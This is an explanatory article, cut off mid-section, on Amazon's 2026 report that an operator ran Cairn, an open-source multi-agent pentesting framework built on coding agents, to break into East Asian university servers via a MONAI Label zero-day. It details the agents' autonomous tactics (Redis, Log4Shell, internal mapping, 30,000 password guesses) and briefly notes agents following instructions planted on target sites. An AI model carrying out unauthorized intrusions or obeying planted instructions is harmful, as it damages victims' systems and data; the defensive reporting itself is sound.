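# Amazon's November 2026 report that hackers' Cairn AI agents found and exploited a zero-day

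## What Amazon reported, and the terms needed to follow it

On November 20, 2026, Amazon's threat-intelligence team reported that hackers had used AI agents to find and exploit a previously unreported software flaw. The agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, ran on Cairn, an open-source framework for testing the security of computer systems. They targeted universities in East Asia, outside mainland China. Most of what the agents tried over about 48 hours from September 8 failed, but on one university's server they found a flaw in a program for working with medical images and used it to take full control of the machine. Amazon believes, with moderate confidence, that whoever ran the campaign has links to China. CJ Moses, chief information security officer of Amazon Integrated Security, published the findings, and Greig (2026) covered them the same day in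 *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*.

Amazon did not name the program, but it is almost certainly MONAI Label, a free, open-source server for labeling medical scans. Reed (2026) noted in *SecBlog Weekly 013* that MONAI Label's maintainers had published a warning about a flaw of this kind two days before Amazon's report and credited Amazon's cloud division, AWS, with discovering it.

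Some headlines made the attack sound faster than it was. One was IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* (2026), where "root access" means full administrative control of a computer. In those 11 minutes, the agents went from mapping the software's interface (the set of requests it accepts from other programs) to being able to write files on the server. They gained root access in a later session, as Reed pointed out when correcting a similar headline at the trade publication Dark Reading. IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026) uses Amazon's own wording, which doesn't mention root access.

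The number of victims is also less certain than much of the coverage suggests, because one takeover is documented and a second is only probable. Greig states as fact that the attacker used the same flaw to breach a second university. But according to Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day*, an entry in a catalog of AI incidents, the operator had pointed the agents into that university's network through a tunnel (a relayed connection), and Amazon inferred that the same flaw had opened a server there.

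### Basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool to carry it out, reads the result and chooses again. An agent asked to book a Friday train to Boston, for example, would open the railway's website, find the nine o'clock full and buy a ticket for the ten o'clock, while an ordinary chatbot would only reply with text. Cairn coordinates several agents working toward one goal. The person or team running Cairn, called the operator, picks the targets and sets the goal, which in the university attacks was to "obtain shell access". Moses wrote that the agents then planned and adjusted their approach "without the operator choosing each next step".

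Cairn's stated purpose is penetration testing, which *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes as hacking that companies pay for to test their own defenses. Penetration testers use the same methods as criminal hackers, but with the owner's permission, so a tool that can find a way into a client's network can also find a way into a stranger's.

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can exploit while the maintainers are still unaware of it, so no fix exists. The name refers to the number of days the maintainers have had to fix it. NYU's *AI agents are getting better at writing code* explains that such flaws are dangerous because hackers can break into live systems before a patch is available. Suppose a thief discovers, before the manufacturer does, that a certain model of hotel lock opens if you slide a plastic card in at the right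 angle. The thief can then steal from guests even if they lock their doors. Once the manufacturer learns of the flaw and offers a repair, it is no longer a zero-day, but every lock that hasn't been repaired is still vulnerable.

The flaw in MONAI Label was a path traversal. In this type of flaw, a program accepts a file path from a caller without checking that it stays inside the permitted folder, so the caller can read or write files elsewhere.

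Shell access is the ability to run commands on someone else's computer, and root access is shell access with full administrative rights. Ordinary shell access is roughly like sitting down at a colleague's unlocked office laptop. You can open the owner's documents and start programs, but you need the administrator's password to change system settings or look into other people's accounts. A person with root access has, in effect, that password. At the end of the 11 minutes, the agents could put files on the server but did not yet have shell access. A file does nothing until a program runs it, so they still had to find a way to turn writing files into running commands.

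Defenders use a shared catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) to make sure they mean the same flaw once it is public. Each entry has a year and a serial number. The MONAI Label flaw is CVE-2026-133968.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Scores of 9 and above count as critical, and the MONAI Label flaw scores 9.8. In CVSS version 3.1, the base score combines one figure for how easy a flaw is to exploit with another for how much harm a successful attack does. A flaw gets 3.9 for ease of exploitation, the maximum, if a stranger can exploit it over the internet with little difficulty, without logging in or tricking a user. It gets 5.9 for harm if the attacker can then read everything on the affected system, alter it and shut the system down. Together these give 9.8. The score measures potential harm, so a flaw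 can score 9.8 even if no one has ever used it in an attack.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a separate list of flaws that attackers have used, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. CISA set up the catalog in 2021 and ordered federal agencies to fix the listed flaws within set periods, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Agencies also had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalize those that missed a deadline.

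A new directive changed the rules on June 10, 2026. The trade publication Executive Gov lists the four criteria that now decide how urgent a fix is:

- whether the vulnerable system is open to the public internet
- whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog
- whether an attacker can fully automate the exploit
- how much control a successful attack would give

Agencies have three days to patch the most dangerous flaws and must also check their systems for signs of a break-in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. CISA added the MONAI Label flaw to the catalog on Monday, November 23, with a deadline of Thursday, November 26, which fits the three-day rule. The deadline binds only US federal agencies, so for a university or private hospital that runs MONAI Label, the listing is a strong warning with no legal force.

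### Amazon's threat-intelligence team and its confidence levels

A company's threat-intelligence team tries to learn which attackers are active, what tools they use and whom they target, so that defenders can block the next attempt. One common method is the honeypot, a decoy server with no real users, where almost any visitor is suspect. Amazon runs a honeypot network called MadPot. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* describes how MadPot detected attempts to exploit a flaw in Citrix systems before the flaw became public. In October 2026, Amazon said attacks on PHP2Shell, a set of flaws in the web programming language PHP, had begun four days before the patches came out (Riley, 2026, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*).

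The case began on September 10, when Amazon's analysts came across a Cairn web interface that the operator had carelessly left open to the internet without a password. Such an interface is called an exposed panel. Anyone who found it could read the history of the campaign, including the operator's instructions and the agents' output. Investigators usually have to reconstruct an attack from traces on the victim's machines, but this history let Amazon follow it from the attacker's side and time one step to the minute.

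Amazon has practical reasons to pay for this work. AWS rents computing power to a great many organizations, so a new attack tool is likely to reach some of its customers eventually, and its large network lets its analysts see attacks that a smaller company would miss. Amazon also sells security services, and a striking report is good publicity for them, which is a reason for some care with the report's emphasis but does little to undermine the logs. Outsiders have a harder problem because AWS would not name the universities or their country, as Greig reported, so reporters cannot ask the victims for their version. AWS did work with a government partner to notify the universities.

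Reports of this kind grade their conclusions with phrases such as "moderate confidence" and "high confidence". Private analysts took these from government intelligence services, where the grade describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgment. US intelligence agencies generally use "high confidence" to mean that a judgment rests on good information from more than one source. "Moderate confidence" means that the information is credible and the conclusion plausible, but the evidence is too thin or too poorly corroborated for the higher grade. Neither phrase stands for a fixed percentage, and a high-confidence judgment can still be wrong. A mechanic who hears a squeal from the front wheel might say with moderate confidence that the brake pads are worn, and with high confidence after taking the wheel off and measuring the pads.

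Amazon used both grades. It has high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, because its analysts found no fix, bug report, advisory or earlier mention of it in vulnerability databases. Other researchers can repeat much of that search, so this is one of the easier claims in the report to check. But finding no record of the flaw cannot rule out that another attacker had discovered it earlier and kept it secret.

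Amazon gave the moderate grade to its claim that the operator was "Chinese-nexus". Analysts use this label for activity that appears linked to China, without naming a group or proving that the state directed it. Amazon based its judgment on the language of the prompts, the time zone of the timestamps and the choice of targets. As Reed observed, an operator could fake the language and the time zone, so the lower grade seems right.

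### Timeline

Researchers and governments published most of what they know about Cairn between late September and early December 2026, sometimes months after the attacks.

- **By July 2026:** Cairn is available as open-source software.
- **July:** A financially motivated operator begins using Cairn and other AI tools against online retailers.
- **September 8:** The attacks on East Asian universities begin.
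- **September 10:** Amazon finds the operator's exposed panel.
- **September 22:** The security firm Gambit Security publishes an interim report on the retail attacks.
- **October 19:** The security firm NorForge publishes a study of more than 20 exposed panels, by Snorre (2026), in *Inside Cairn*.
- **November 12:** Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, publishes *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026).
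- **November 13:** The FBI issues an alert about ARTEX, a different AI attack framework, as covered by Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*.
- **November 16:** Google reports that attackers are using Cairn (Greig puts this a day later).
- **November 18:** MONAI Label's maintainers publish their security advisory.
- **November 20:** Amazon publishes its report on the university attacks.
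- **November 22:** The maintainers release MONAI Label 0.8.6, which fixes the flaw.
- **November 23:** CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog.
- **November 30:** CISA names Cairn in an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026).
- **Week of November 30:** The AI search company Perplexity describes a Cairn attack from the target's side, and Canada confirms break-ins to government networks, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *CISA warnt vor KI-Angriffsframeworks*.
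- **December 5:** The FBI issues a public warning about AI-driven attacks, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026).

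## Spring and summer 2026: what Cairn is and how it works

A developer using the account name oritera created Cairn in April 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *Cairn*, a profile of the project by the software agency DEV.co, gives the April date and lists a release on May 10. By June 30, about 1,900 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, the project, and there were 269 forks, which are separate copies that their owners can change. Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, notes that the security company Cisco Talos has an unrelated tool called CAIRN that uses AI to hunt for malware.

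In *Cairn*, the project's README (introductory page), the developer oritera calls the software a "general-purpose problem-solving engine" and suggests using it for mathematical proofs, finding new software flaws and penetration testing. The developer reports results only for penetration testing. Amazon described Cairn more narrowly, as a research and problem-solving engine for defenders, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026).

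Cairn is free under the GNU Affero General Public License, version 3. Anyone may run, copy and change it, but those who let other people use a changed version over a network must offer them its source code. Companies that don't want to publish their changes can ask oritera for a commercial license. The license does not limit what people use the software for. Under a separate disclaimer, users may run Cairn only where they have explicit authorization, and the developers accept no responsibility for misuse. The software does not enforce the authorization rule. DEV.co noted that Cairn doesn't check whether a target is legitimate, so operators must do that themselves.

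### The Tencent contest

Cairn's best-known result comes from a hacking contest for AI agents run by the Chinese technology company Tencent. At the first edition, in 2025, teams had to build agents that could carry out a fully automated attack, and 238 teams with 518 members took part, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon* (2025). The second edition drew 610 teams and 1,345 people, and Cairn's team was the only one to solve all 54 problems.

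It still finished third, according to the README, which doesn't explain how the only team with a perfect score ended up behind two others. The organizers may also have given points for speed, as many hacking contests do, which would let a faster team miss a problem or two and still rank higher.

According to oritera, the complete system ran for the first time at 4 a.m. on the day of the contest. Nobody had trained or tuned a model for it, and it had no specialized hacking tools. This suggests that much of the hacking skill was already in the language models. Measuring what Cairn added would require testing the same models on the same problems with and without it, and oritera reports no such comparison. Contest problems are also easier than real targets in one respect, because the organizers make sure that each has a solution, while a real server may have no flaw that an outsider can reach.

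### Searching for a path

In the README, oritera describes penetration testing as a search through a "state space". A state is what the tester knows and controls at a given moment, and the state space is the set of all possible states. At first, the state may be only a server's address. Later it may include a list of the programs running on the server, and later still a working password.

If a tester has *b* possible actions at every step and a successful route takes *d* steps, there are *b*^*d* possible sequences of actions. With 10 actions and 12 steps, that is 10^12, or a trillion. Nobody can try them all, so the searcher needs a way to tell which routes look promising. A chess program uses a scoring function that estimates how good each position is. Cairn instead relies on a language model, which reads what is known so far and proposes what to try next. The model's judgment is often good,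 but it doesn't guarantee that the search will find a route, or that the route will be short.

### The board and the three tasks

Each Cairn task is a project with an origin (what the operator knows at the start) and a goal. Everything the agents learn about a project goes on a shared board, which holds three kinds of entry:

- facts, which are findings that an agent reports as confirmed
- intents, which are directions that an agent has proposed exploring
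- hints, which a person can add at any time

An intent starts from an entry already on the board, and carrying it out produces a new fact, which can lead to further intents. The entries therefore form a branching graph that grows from the origin toward the goal. Cairn displays this graph on screen, and Snorre published a picture of one from a real attack, in which one branch reached the goal and several others did not.

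The agents add to the graph by carrying out three types of task.

| Task | What the agent works from | What it does | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | The origin and goal of a new project | Tries to solve the whole problem directly | One fact, plus a notice of completion if it succeeded |
| Reason | The whole board | Judges whether the project has reached its goal and, if not, what to explore next | A notice of completion, new intents, or nothing |
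| Explore | One intent, with the board as background | Carries out that intent | One fact |

A project begins with a bootstrap task, because an easy problem may not need a search. If the bootstrap task fails, reason and explore tasks follow each other until an agent declares the goal met or the operator stops the project. An agent claims an intent before exploring it, so that two agents don't do the same work.

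The README defines a fact as a "confirmed, objective finding", but the agent that reports a finding is also the one that confirms it. Language models sometimes make false statements, and DEV.co found nothing in Cairn's documentation about handling such errors. If an agent wrongly reports that a password works, the mistake goes on the board as a fact and other agents may build on it. An agent also judges whether a project is complete, so an investigator who finds a project marked complete on an exposed panel still needs evidence that the break-in happened.

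### The server, the dispatcher and the agents

Three pieces of software keep this process running. The server only stores the board and keeps the graph consistent. The dispatcher reads the graph, identifies which tasks are due and assigns them to agents, which oritera calls workers. The agents run inside containers, which isolate programs from the rest of the computer. Each project has its own container, where several agents can work at the same time.

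Only the dispatcher writes on the board. It sends an agent a prompt, the agent does the task and returns its answer in a set format, and the dispatcher enters that answer on the board. This avoids the conflicts that could arise if several agents changed the graph at once. It may also slow down large operations, since DEV.co identified the dispatcher as a bottleneck that handles scheduling sequentially.

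In *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*, the software developer slabb (2026) ran Cairn safely with a mock agent, which returns answers without doing any work. At the start of the log, the dispatcher hands out a bootstrap task under project 001, intent 001, and records it as finished three seconds later. In a real project, a language model would work on the problem between those two log entries, for anywhere from a few seconds to several hours.

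Cairn relies on one of three existing coding agents for its reasoning: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Pi, an open-source program that can use models from many companies. These agents can already do most of what a penetration tester does at a keyboard. Cairn has no language model of its own, so the operator supplies the accounts and pays for the models. When the operator uses a hosted model rather than a downloaded one, the company running it is among the few outsiders who could notice misuse of Cairn as it happens.

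A later version of the README, *Cairn*, describes a "local mode" in which the agents run directly on the operator's machine, with the operator's permissions, rather than in isolated containers. This makes Cairn simpler to set up, but an agent that makes a mistake or follows malicious instructions planted on a target's website could damage the operator's files.

### A worked example

Suppose a team at a puzzle contest gives Cairn a list of five cities, each with a number: Cairo 5, Lima 3, Tokyo 2, Madrid 4 and Stockholm 6. The answer is a five-letter English word, and the contest's website shows whether a word is right. The list is the origin, and the goal is a word that the website accepts. Suppose also that the model doesn't solve the puzzle in the bootstrap task, though a current model probably would solve one this easy.

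1. An agent carries out the bootstrap task. It tries the first letters of the cities, gets C, L, T, M, S, and returns a fact: the initials in the order given do not spell a word.
2. A second agent carries out a reason task. It reads the board, sees that nobody has used the numbers yet and returns two intents. One is to use each number to pick a letter from the name of the city. The other is to sort the cities by number and read the initials again.
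3. Two agents explore these intents at the same time. The first takes the fifth letter of Cairo, the third of Lima and so on, and gets O, M, O, R, H. The second gets T, L, M, C, S. Both are dead ends, and both go on the board as facts.
4. A member of the team remembers that an organizer told everyone to "think bigger than the city", and adds this to the board as a hint. The agent that carries out the next reason task reads the hint along with the failures, and proposes replacing each city with its country before using the numbers.
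5. Another agent explores that intent. The fifth letter of Egypt is T, the third of Peru is R, the second of Japan is A, the fourth of Spain is I and the sixth of Sweden is N. The agent enters TRAIN on the website, which accepts it, and returns this as a fact. In a last reason task, an agent reads the new fact and declares the project complete.

The agent in step 4 built on a failed attempt that was on the board. That attempt had used the right method, picking letters by number, but on the wrong words, so the agent only had to change the words. The team member who gave the hint didn't know the answer and didn't tell any agent what to do, and the agents might have thought of countries later without help.

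In an attack on a server, the origin would be the server's address and the facts would be things like the name and version of a program running on it. The process is otherwise the same.

### Why the agents share a board and have no roles

Many systems with several AI agents give each agent a specialized job. Help Net Security's *BlacksmithAI* describes a penetration-testing framework of this kind. One agent gathers information about the target, a second scans it, a third looks for weaknesses, a fourth exploits them and a fifth examines what the break-in has made possible. A coordinating agent passes work to the others.

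Any Cairn agent can carry out any of the three tasks, and its next task depends on what is on the board. The agents have no fixed roles partly because Cairn is meant to solve problems of many kinds, and some, such as mathematical proofs, have no scanning stage. Another reason is that real break-ins seldom proceed in a neat order. A tester trying to exploit one program may find a password for another and have to go back to gathering information. In Cairn, that discovery becomes another fact, which an agent can use in the next reason task.

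The agents also can't send each other messages, so the board is their only means of coordination. If agents could talk in pairs, two might share a discovery that a third needed but never received. Each agent also starts its task without any memory of earlier ones, as DEV.co notes, and catches up by reading the board. This suits language models, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A single model working for 16 hours would produce far more output than it could reread, while the board keeps a short statement of each result. However, anything an agent notices but leaves out of its fact is lost to the others.

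The idea is much older than language models. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a program for recognizing spoken sentences, around what they called a blackboard. Separate modules each handled one aspect of speech, such as syllables, words or grammar. A module that recognized a likely word posted it on the blackboard, where the grammar module could check whether it fitted the words around it. The modules never called on each other directly. AI researchers later used this "blackboard architecture" for other problems where nobody could predict which kind of knowledge would be needed next.

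Cairn uses a blackboard, as Hearsay-II did, but has one kind of agent instead of specialists. Hearsay-II needed specialists because each module could do only one thing, whereas a modern language model can read a technical manual, write a program and guess at a password. The README also uses the biological term "stigmergy", which means coordination through traces left in a shared environment. Ants do this when they follow other ants' scent trails to food, with no ant directing the rest.

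### Persistence, parallel work and a written record

Cairn keeps searching for as long as its agents propose new intents and the operator pays for the models, whereas a human tester will usually want to stop after ten hours of failure. Reuters reviewed the records of one criminal operator and reported that a successful break-in typically took around 23 hours of probing, in a story carried by Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). This persistence matters most against targets whose weaknesses are tedious to find, because boredom and the cost of labor used to give those targets some protection.

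The agents can also work in parallel on different intents within a project and on different projects. An operator with a hundred targets can create a hundred projects, limited mainly by computing power and the model companies' fees.

An attack with Cairn takes less skill than the same attack by hand. Operators state the goal in ordinary language, and the criminal in the Reuters story described the preferred methods in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Setting up the software takes some technical knowledge. DEV.co rated its complexity as high, while slabb had a copy running after four commands, though with a mock agent that needed no account with a model company. Cairn does much of the work of breaking into a server, but the operator still has to choose targets, get access to capable models and know what to do with the server afterwards.

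Finally, the design produces a written record, because the agents can't work together unless their findings are on the board. Cairn also comes without a login, as slabb confirmed by reading its source code, which helps explain the exposed panels. Snorre found the names of targets, their weaknesses, and stolen passwords and keys on these panels. Some of the panels seemed to belong to legitimate penetration testers, who were exposing their own clients. Those panels are also some of the best evidence that people use Cairn for its stated purpose.

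Each fact in the record is an agent's summary of what happened, so it may leave out failed commands or misreport a result. DEV.co also warned that the agents' behavior may be hard to reproduce, because they decide what to do as they go. Starting the same project again could produce a different graph.

### Sela's comparison with ARTEX

Eyal Sela, director of threat intelligence at Gambit Security, wrote the September report on attacks against online retailers. Sela told Greig's publication, The Record, that Cairn is more significant than ARTEX, the attack framework in the FBI's November alert, because Cairn is a general-purpose tool with "no internal structuring for cybersecurity". Sela thinks more generic tools impose less structure on how they solve a task and are harder to predict.

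This matters to defenders because many of them look for patterns. If a tool always scans a network the same way and then tries the same list of exploits, a security team can learn the sequence and raise an alarm when the first steps appear. An agent that chooses its next step based on what is on the board follows no fixed sequence. Two Cairn attacks on similar servers could start differently and diverge further as the agents made different discoveries.

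But the argument applies better to the order of an attack's steps than to the steps themselves. At one university the agents tried Log4Shell, a flaw that has been public since 2021, and tested more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. Security products have looked for both for years, and a flood of failed logins is easy to notice whatever comes before it. Each language model may also tend to produce similar actions from one attack to the next, even though Cairn doesn't require it. Sela gave The Record no measurements comparing the two tools. A useful comparison would be to run each tool many times against the same practice network and count how often the same sequences of actions came up.

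Predictability only partly determines whether Cairn is the more significant tool. A predictable tool can do more damage than an unpredictable one if more attackers use it or if its targets are poorly defended.

### The developer's response

The developer responded to the abuse in a short post on X, writing as le1xia0. The post described Cairn as a new type of multi-agent architecture that "was not designed for hacking attacks" and said the developer did not intend harmful use. When Reuters sent a list of questions in October, the developer acknowledged the message but did not immediately answer the questions, according to Claims Journal.

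The denial is more believable for harmful attacks than for hacking in general. Cairn became known through a hacking contest, and its README lists getting a shell as an example goal. The operator in the university attacks typed almost the same thing. Penetration testers also try to get shells, so the example does not indicate bad intent, but it does mean that an attacker could use Cairn as published.

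Cairn's code was apparently still available on GitHub in late November, since Zorz linked to it and quoted its description on November 23, three days after Amazon's report. That month, the Chinese security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI, another AI penetration-testing tool that attackers had abused, but independent forks remained accessible, as The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reported. Taking down Cairn would stop newcomers from finding the official copy and might slow further development, but it would have the same problem with forks, since 269 already existed by the end of June, almost three months before Gambit's report.

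## September 8 to 10, 2026: the attacks on universities and the attempts that failed

The Cairn server that Amazon's analysts found on September 10 contained each task's settings, the operator's prompts and a history of the agents' actions, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). Cairn comes without a login, so the operator was responsible for restricting access. The history showed a campaign of roughly 48 hours that began on September 8, so it was ending or had just ended when the analysts found the server. The attacks may have lasted longer than Amazon could see, since the operator could have moved to another server.

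### What a Cairn history can show

The history is good evidence of what the operator asked for and how the agents went about it. It also includes the failures, which most accounts of real attacks leave out because attackers seldom publicize them and victims often don't notice them.

But the history covers only what went through Cairn. The board doesn't show whether an operator scanned a network with another program or discussed targets with colleagues. For instance, Amazon could see that the operator gave the agents a tunnel into a second university, but had to infer how the operator had set it up.

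The history also covers only the attackers' side, so it may show that a login failed but not whether the password was wrong or the server had locked the account. The universities' logs might settle such questions, but Bot Mutiny reported that the universities were not AWS customers, so Amazon probably could not see their machines directly.

### Addresses and a goal

The human operator gave Cairn a list of IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet, for universities in East Asia outside mainland China. The operator also typed in the goal, which was always some variation of "obtain shell access", and the agents decided how to pursue it.

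An IP address gives very little information about the computer behind it, so the agents had to find out which programs each machine was running before they could look for a weakness in one of them. The goal of shell access was easier to work with because an agent could check whether it had succeeded by running a harmless command and seeing whether the other computer responded. With a vaguer goal, such as finding something valuable, the agents would have had to guess what the operator cared about.

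What the operator wanted from the universities isn't clear from the goal. It could have been research data, computing power or a base for attacking other networks. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Greig mentions any stolen data in covering Amazon's findings.

### Sixteen hours against an open database

The longest failed attempt that Amazon described began with a Redis database at one university. Redis is fast because it keeps data in memory instead of on disk, and websites use it for tasks such as tracking who is logged in. This database accepted connections without a password, which is a common mistake. In 2025 the security company Wiz estimated that about 330,000 Redis databases were exposed to the internet and about 60,000 of them had no authentication, according to iTnews' *Ancient, critical "RediShell" bug menaces thousands of servers*.

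A stranger who can connect to an open Redis database can usually read its contents, and often change or delete them. This isn't the same as shell access, because the database's commands are meant for managing data, not for running other programs. The agents tried known techniques for turning database access into shell access, and when those failed, they moved on to other programs nearby.

KBY Technologies' *Amazon: AI Agents Found a MONAI Label Zero-Day Themselves* (2026) gives the fullest account of what came next. The agents tried Log4Shell against another service on the same machine, but it did not work. Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in many Java programs, and it can let an attacker run code on a server by sending it text that Log4j will record. Datadog Security Labs' *The gift that keeps on giving* (2024) describes attackers still using the flaw to hijack servers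 for cryptocurrency mining almost three years after it became public.

The agents then turned to a neighboring Qdrant database, which AI applications use to find similar items. A weakness in the database let them send requests through it, and they used this to map the internal network behind it. Similarly, a caller who asks a company's receptionist for one extension after another can learn which extensions exist, even if nobody who answers tells them anything. Finally, the agents tried usernames and passwords on several services, including PostgreSQL (another database) and SSH (the standard way to log in to a computer remotely). None of these logins worked either.

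The operation took about 16 hours and 148 actions. Greig and Bot Mutiny both count the Log4Shell attempt as part of it, though some summaries could suggest a separate attack. KBY Technologies' wording could mean that the agents spent all 16 hours on Redis before trying anything else. The 16 hours more likely included the Log4Shell attempt, since two of the three accounts support that reading and KBY's doesn't rule it out.

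Over the sixteen hours, the agents averaged one action about every six and a half minutes. An agent can send a command to a database in well under a second, so an "action" was probably more than one command, perhaps a complete Cairn task in which the agent ran many commands and considered the results. Bot Mutiny also calls the actions sequential, which suggests that the agents worked on this target one step at a time, although Cairn can run several agents at once.

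In this operation, the agents' advantage over a person was endurance more than speed. A skilled person could match their pace for an afternoon, but few could keep it up for 16 hours. Amazon's CJ Moses emphasized that the agents had worked "without breaks, sleep, or working-hour constraints".

### More than 30,000 login attempts

The other reported failure was an attack on a university's GPU server and other systems on the same network. Researchers use GPUs, a type of processor, to train AI models, so such a server can be valuable for its computing power alone. It isn't clear whether this was the same university that had the open Redis database.

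The agents first collected about 80 real usernames from faculty directories, laboratory websites, archived web pages and academic papers. Papers are an easy source because they usually include an author's email address, and the part before the @ sign is often also the author's username. A university can't do much about this without making its researchers harder to reach.

The agents then tested more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords over more than six hours, or about 1.4 a second if the run lasted six hours. Using a language model to make each guess separately would be slow and expensive, so an agent almost certainly started an ordinary program to do the guessing. This is also why the pace differs so much from that of the Redis operation, where the agents had to keep deciding what to try next.

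The 30,000 attempts, divided evenly among 80 usernames, come to about 375 passwords for each person. There are 62^8, or about 218 trillion, possible eight-character passwords made of letters and digits. Trying them all on a single account at 1.4 guesses a second would take about five million years.

Guessing can still work because people choose predictable passwords and the attacker needs only one working login. If each of the 80 people independently had a 1% chance of using a password on the agents' list, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55%. With a 0.1% chance per person, it would be about 8%. The attempt was therefore reasonable, and its failure is weak evidence that the passwords were better than average.

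The attempts may also have failed because the servers accepted only cryptographic keys for remote logins, as many servers do, and these keys are far too long to guess. Other servers lock an account after a few wrong passwords, in which case most of the 30,000 attempts would have been useless even if one had contained the right password.

### Which defenses held

Each of the failed methods has a well-known defense. Log4Shell doesn't work on a server that has an updated version of Log4j or never used it. Password guessing doesn't work if everyone has a strong password or the server doesn't accept passwords. Amazon's reported findings don't show which of these protections the universities had, but they must have had at least one against each method that failed.

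The failed attack on the Redis database is harder to explain, because the owner had not set a password, the most obvious protection. KBY Technologies calls both targets where the attacks failed "hardened-looking", which seems too strong a description of this one. Something else must have stopped the agents. Redis may have been running under an account with few rights, for example, so that a technique that gives an attacker control of another machine had no effect on this one. The installed version may also have blocked the older techniques.

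Attacks on other open databases have succeeded. Hunt.io's *Redis Cryptomining Botnet Compromised 3,562 Servers, Exposed by the Operator's Own Files* describes a botnet, or network of hijacked computers, whose operator searched the internet for Redis servers and checked whether they required a password. A botnet of this kind can skip a server that is hard to break into because there are thousands of others to try, whereas Cairn's agents spent 16 hours on one. A badly configured server may survive botnets for years and then be compromised by an attacker that takes the time to examine everything around it.

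Detection appears to have worked less well. The agents kept guessing passwords for more than six hours, although so many failed logins are easy to notice. This suggests that nobody cut off their connection, though an administrator may have seen the attempts and decided that the existing protections were enough. The 148 actions in the Redis operation would have been harder to spot, since they were minutes apart and involved several programs.

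None of the defenses that worked would have helped much on the server running MONAI Label, where the agents got in without a password through a flaw that had no patch.

### Persistence and adaptation

In the Redis operation, the agents chose their steps in response to what they found. They started with the database, moved to another program on the same machine, used a neighboring program to look inside the network and then tried to log in to other services. The hunt for usernames is an even better example, because they had to read several kinds of documents and work out which pieces of text were likely to be usernames. A conventional password-guessing program needs a person to supply the usernames.

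The agents' choices were fairly conventional. Testing an open Redis database, trying Log4Shell and guessing passwords are standard techniques that a competent penetration tester would think of within the first hour. The weakness in Qdrant was a more interesting find. The agents used it to get information that an outsider shouldn't have had. The operation failed to reach its goal, but an attacker who returned later with a better idea could start from what the agents had learned.

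It is hard to say whether 16 hours was too long. The successful break-ins that Reuters examined in another Cairn campaign typically took around 23 hours, so an operator who stopped every project after a few hours would have missed many of them. Cairn can also work on other targets at the same time, so a long failure delays its operator less than it would delay a person working alone.

The failures also don't measure how skilled the agents were. They may have missed an easy way in despite having plenty of time, or there may have been no way into either server with the techniques available in September, in which case even the best human tester would have failed. Only someone who tested the same machines could tell which is true, and no one has published such a test.

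The two failures and one documented takeover are not enough to calculate the agents' success rate, because Greig and Bot Mutiny do not give the number of addresses on the operator's list or the number of projects that the agents ran. Amazon may have picked the most instructive operations, and the agents may have dropped many other addresses after finding nothing to attack.

The agents may not have carried over what they learned from failing, either. Each Cairn project has its own board, so an agent on one project doesn't automatically see the failed approaches recorded on another. Unless the operator put several servers into the same project or copied the results over, the agents' long struggle with Redis would not have helped them with MONAI Label.

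### The missing name of the model

In their accounts of Amazon's findings, Greig, Bot Mutiny and KBY Technologies do not name the language model behind the agents. Amazon's analysts may know it, since they could read the project settings, but a Cairn server's settings don't always identify the model and might show only which coding agent the operator had connected.

The failures are harder to interpret without knowing which model the operator used. The significance of sixteen fruitless hours depends on whether it was one of the strongest models available in September or a cheaper one that was a year behind. It would also help to know whether the model ran on the operator's own computers or on those of a company that could have noticed the attack. According to Reed, Gambit Security identified Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as the model used by the agent directing the separate attacks on online retailers.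 But Reed found no source linking the two operators, so this isn't a good reason to assume that the university attacks used the same model.

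## How the agents found the flaw in MONAI Label and reached root access

In the only documented takeover, the server was running what Amazon called an open-source medical imaging AI application. Reed acknowledges that the link to MONAI Label is an inference, but several details support it. The maintainers' advisory credits AWS, and the MONAI Label flaw is a path traversal in upload handling, as in Amazon's account. The CVE record dates the first attacks to September, the month of the university campaign. Greig also linked to the MONAI Label advisory when reporting that the maintainers had fixed the bug after Amazon contacted them.

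The inference is wrong only if AWS found a second flaw of the same kind in similar software at about the same time. The Hacker News and Constantin name MONAI Label without reservation, but they may have relied on the same advisory, so their agreement adds little evidence.

### What MONAI Label does

AI models that interpret medical scans learn from examples that people have labeled. To teach a model to find the spleen, for instance, a radiologist outlines the spleen on many scans. This is slow because a CT scan can consist of hundreds of images, each showing a slice of the body. MONAI Label speeds it up by having a model draw a first outline, which the radiologist corrects. It can then train the model on the corrected outlines so that the next ones need fewer corrections.

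The radiologist does this in a separate viewing program, which exchanges scans and labels with MONAI Label over a network. This lets several people with ordinary computers share one server that has an expensive GPU.

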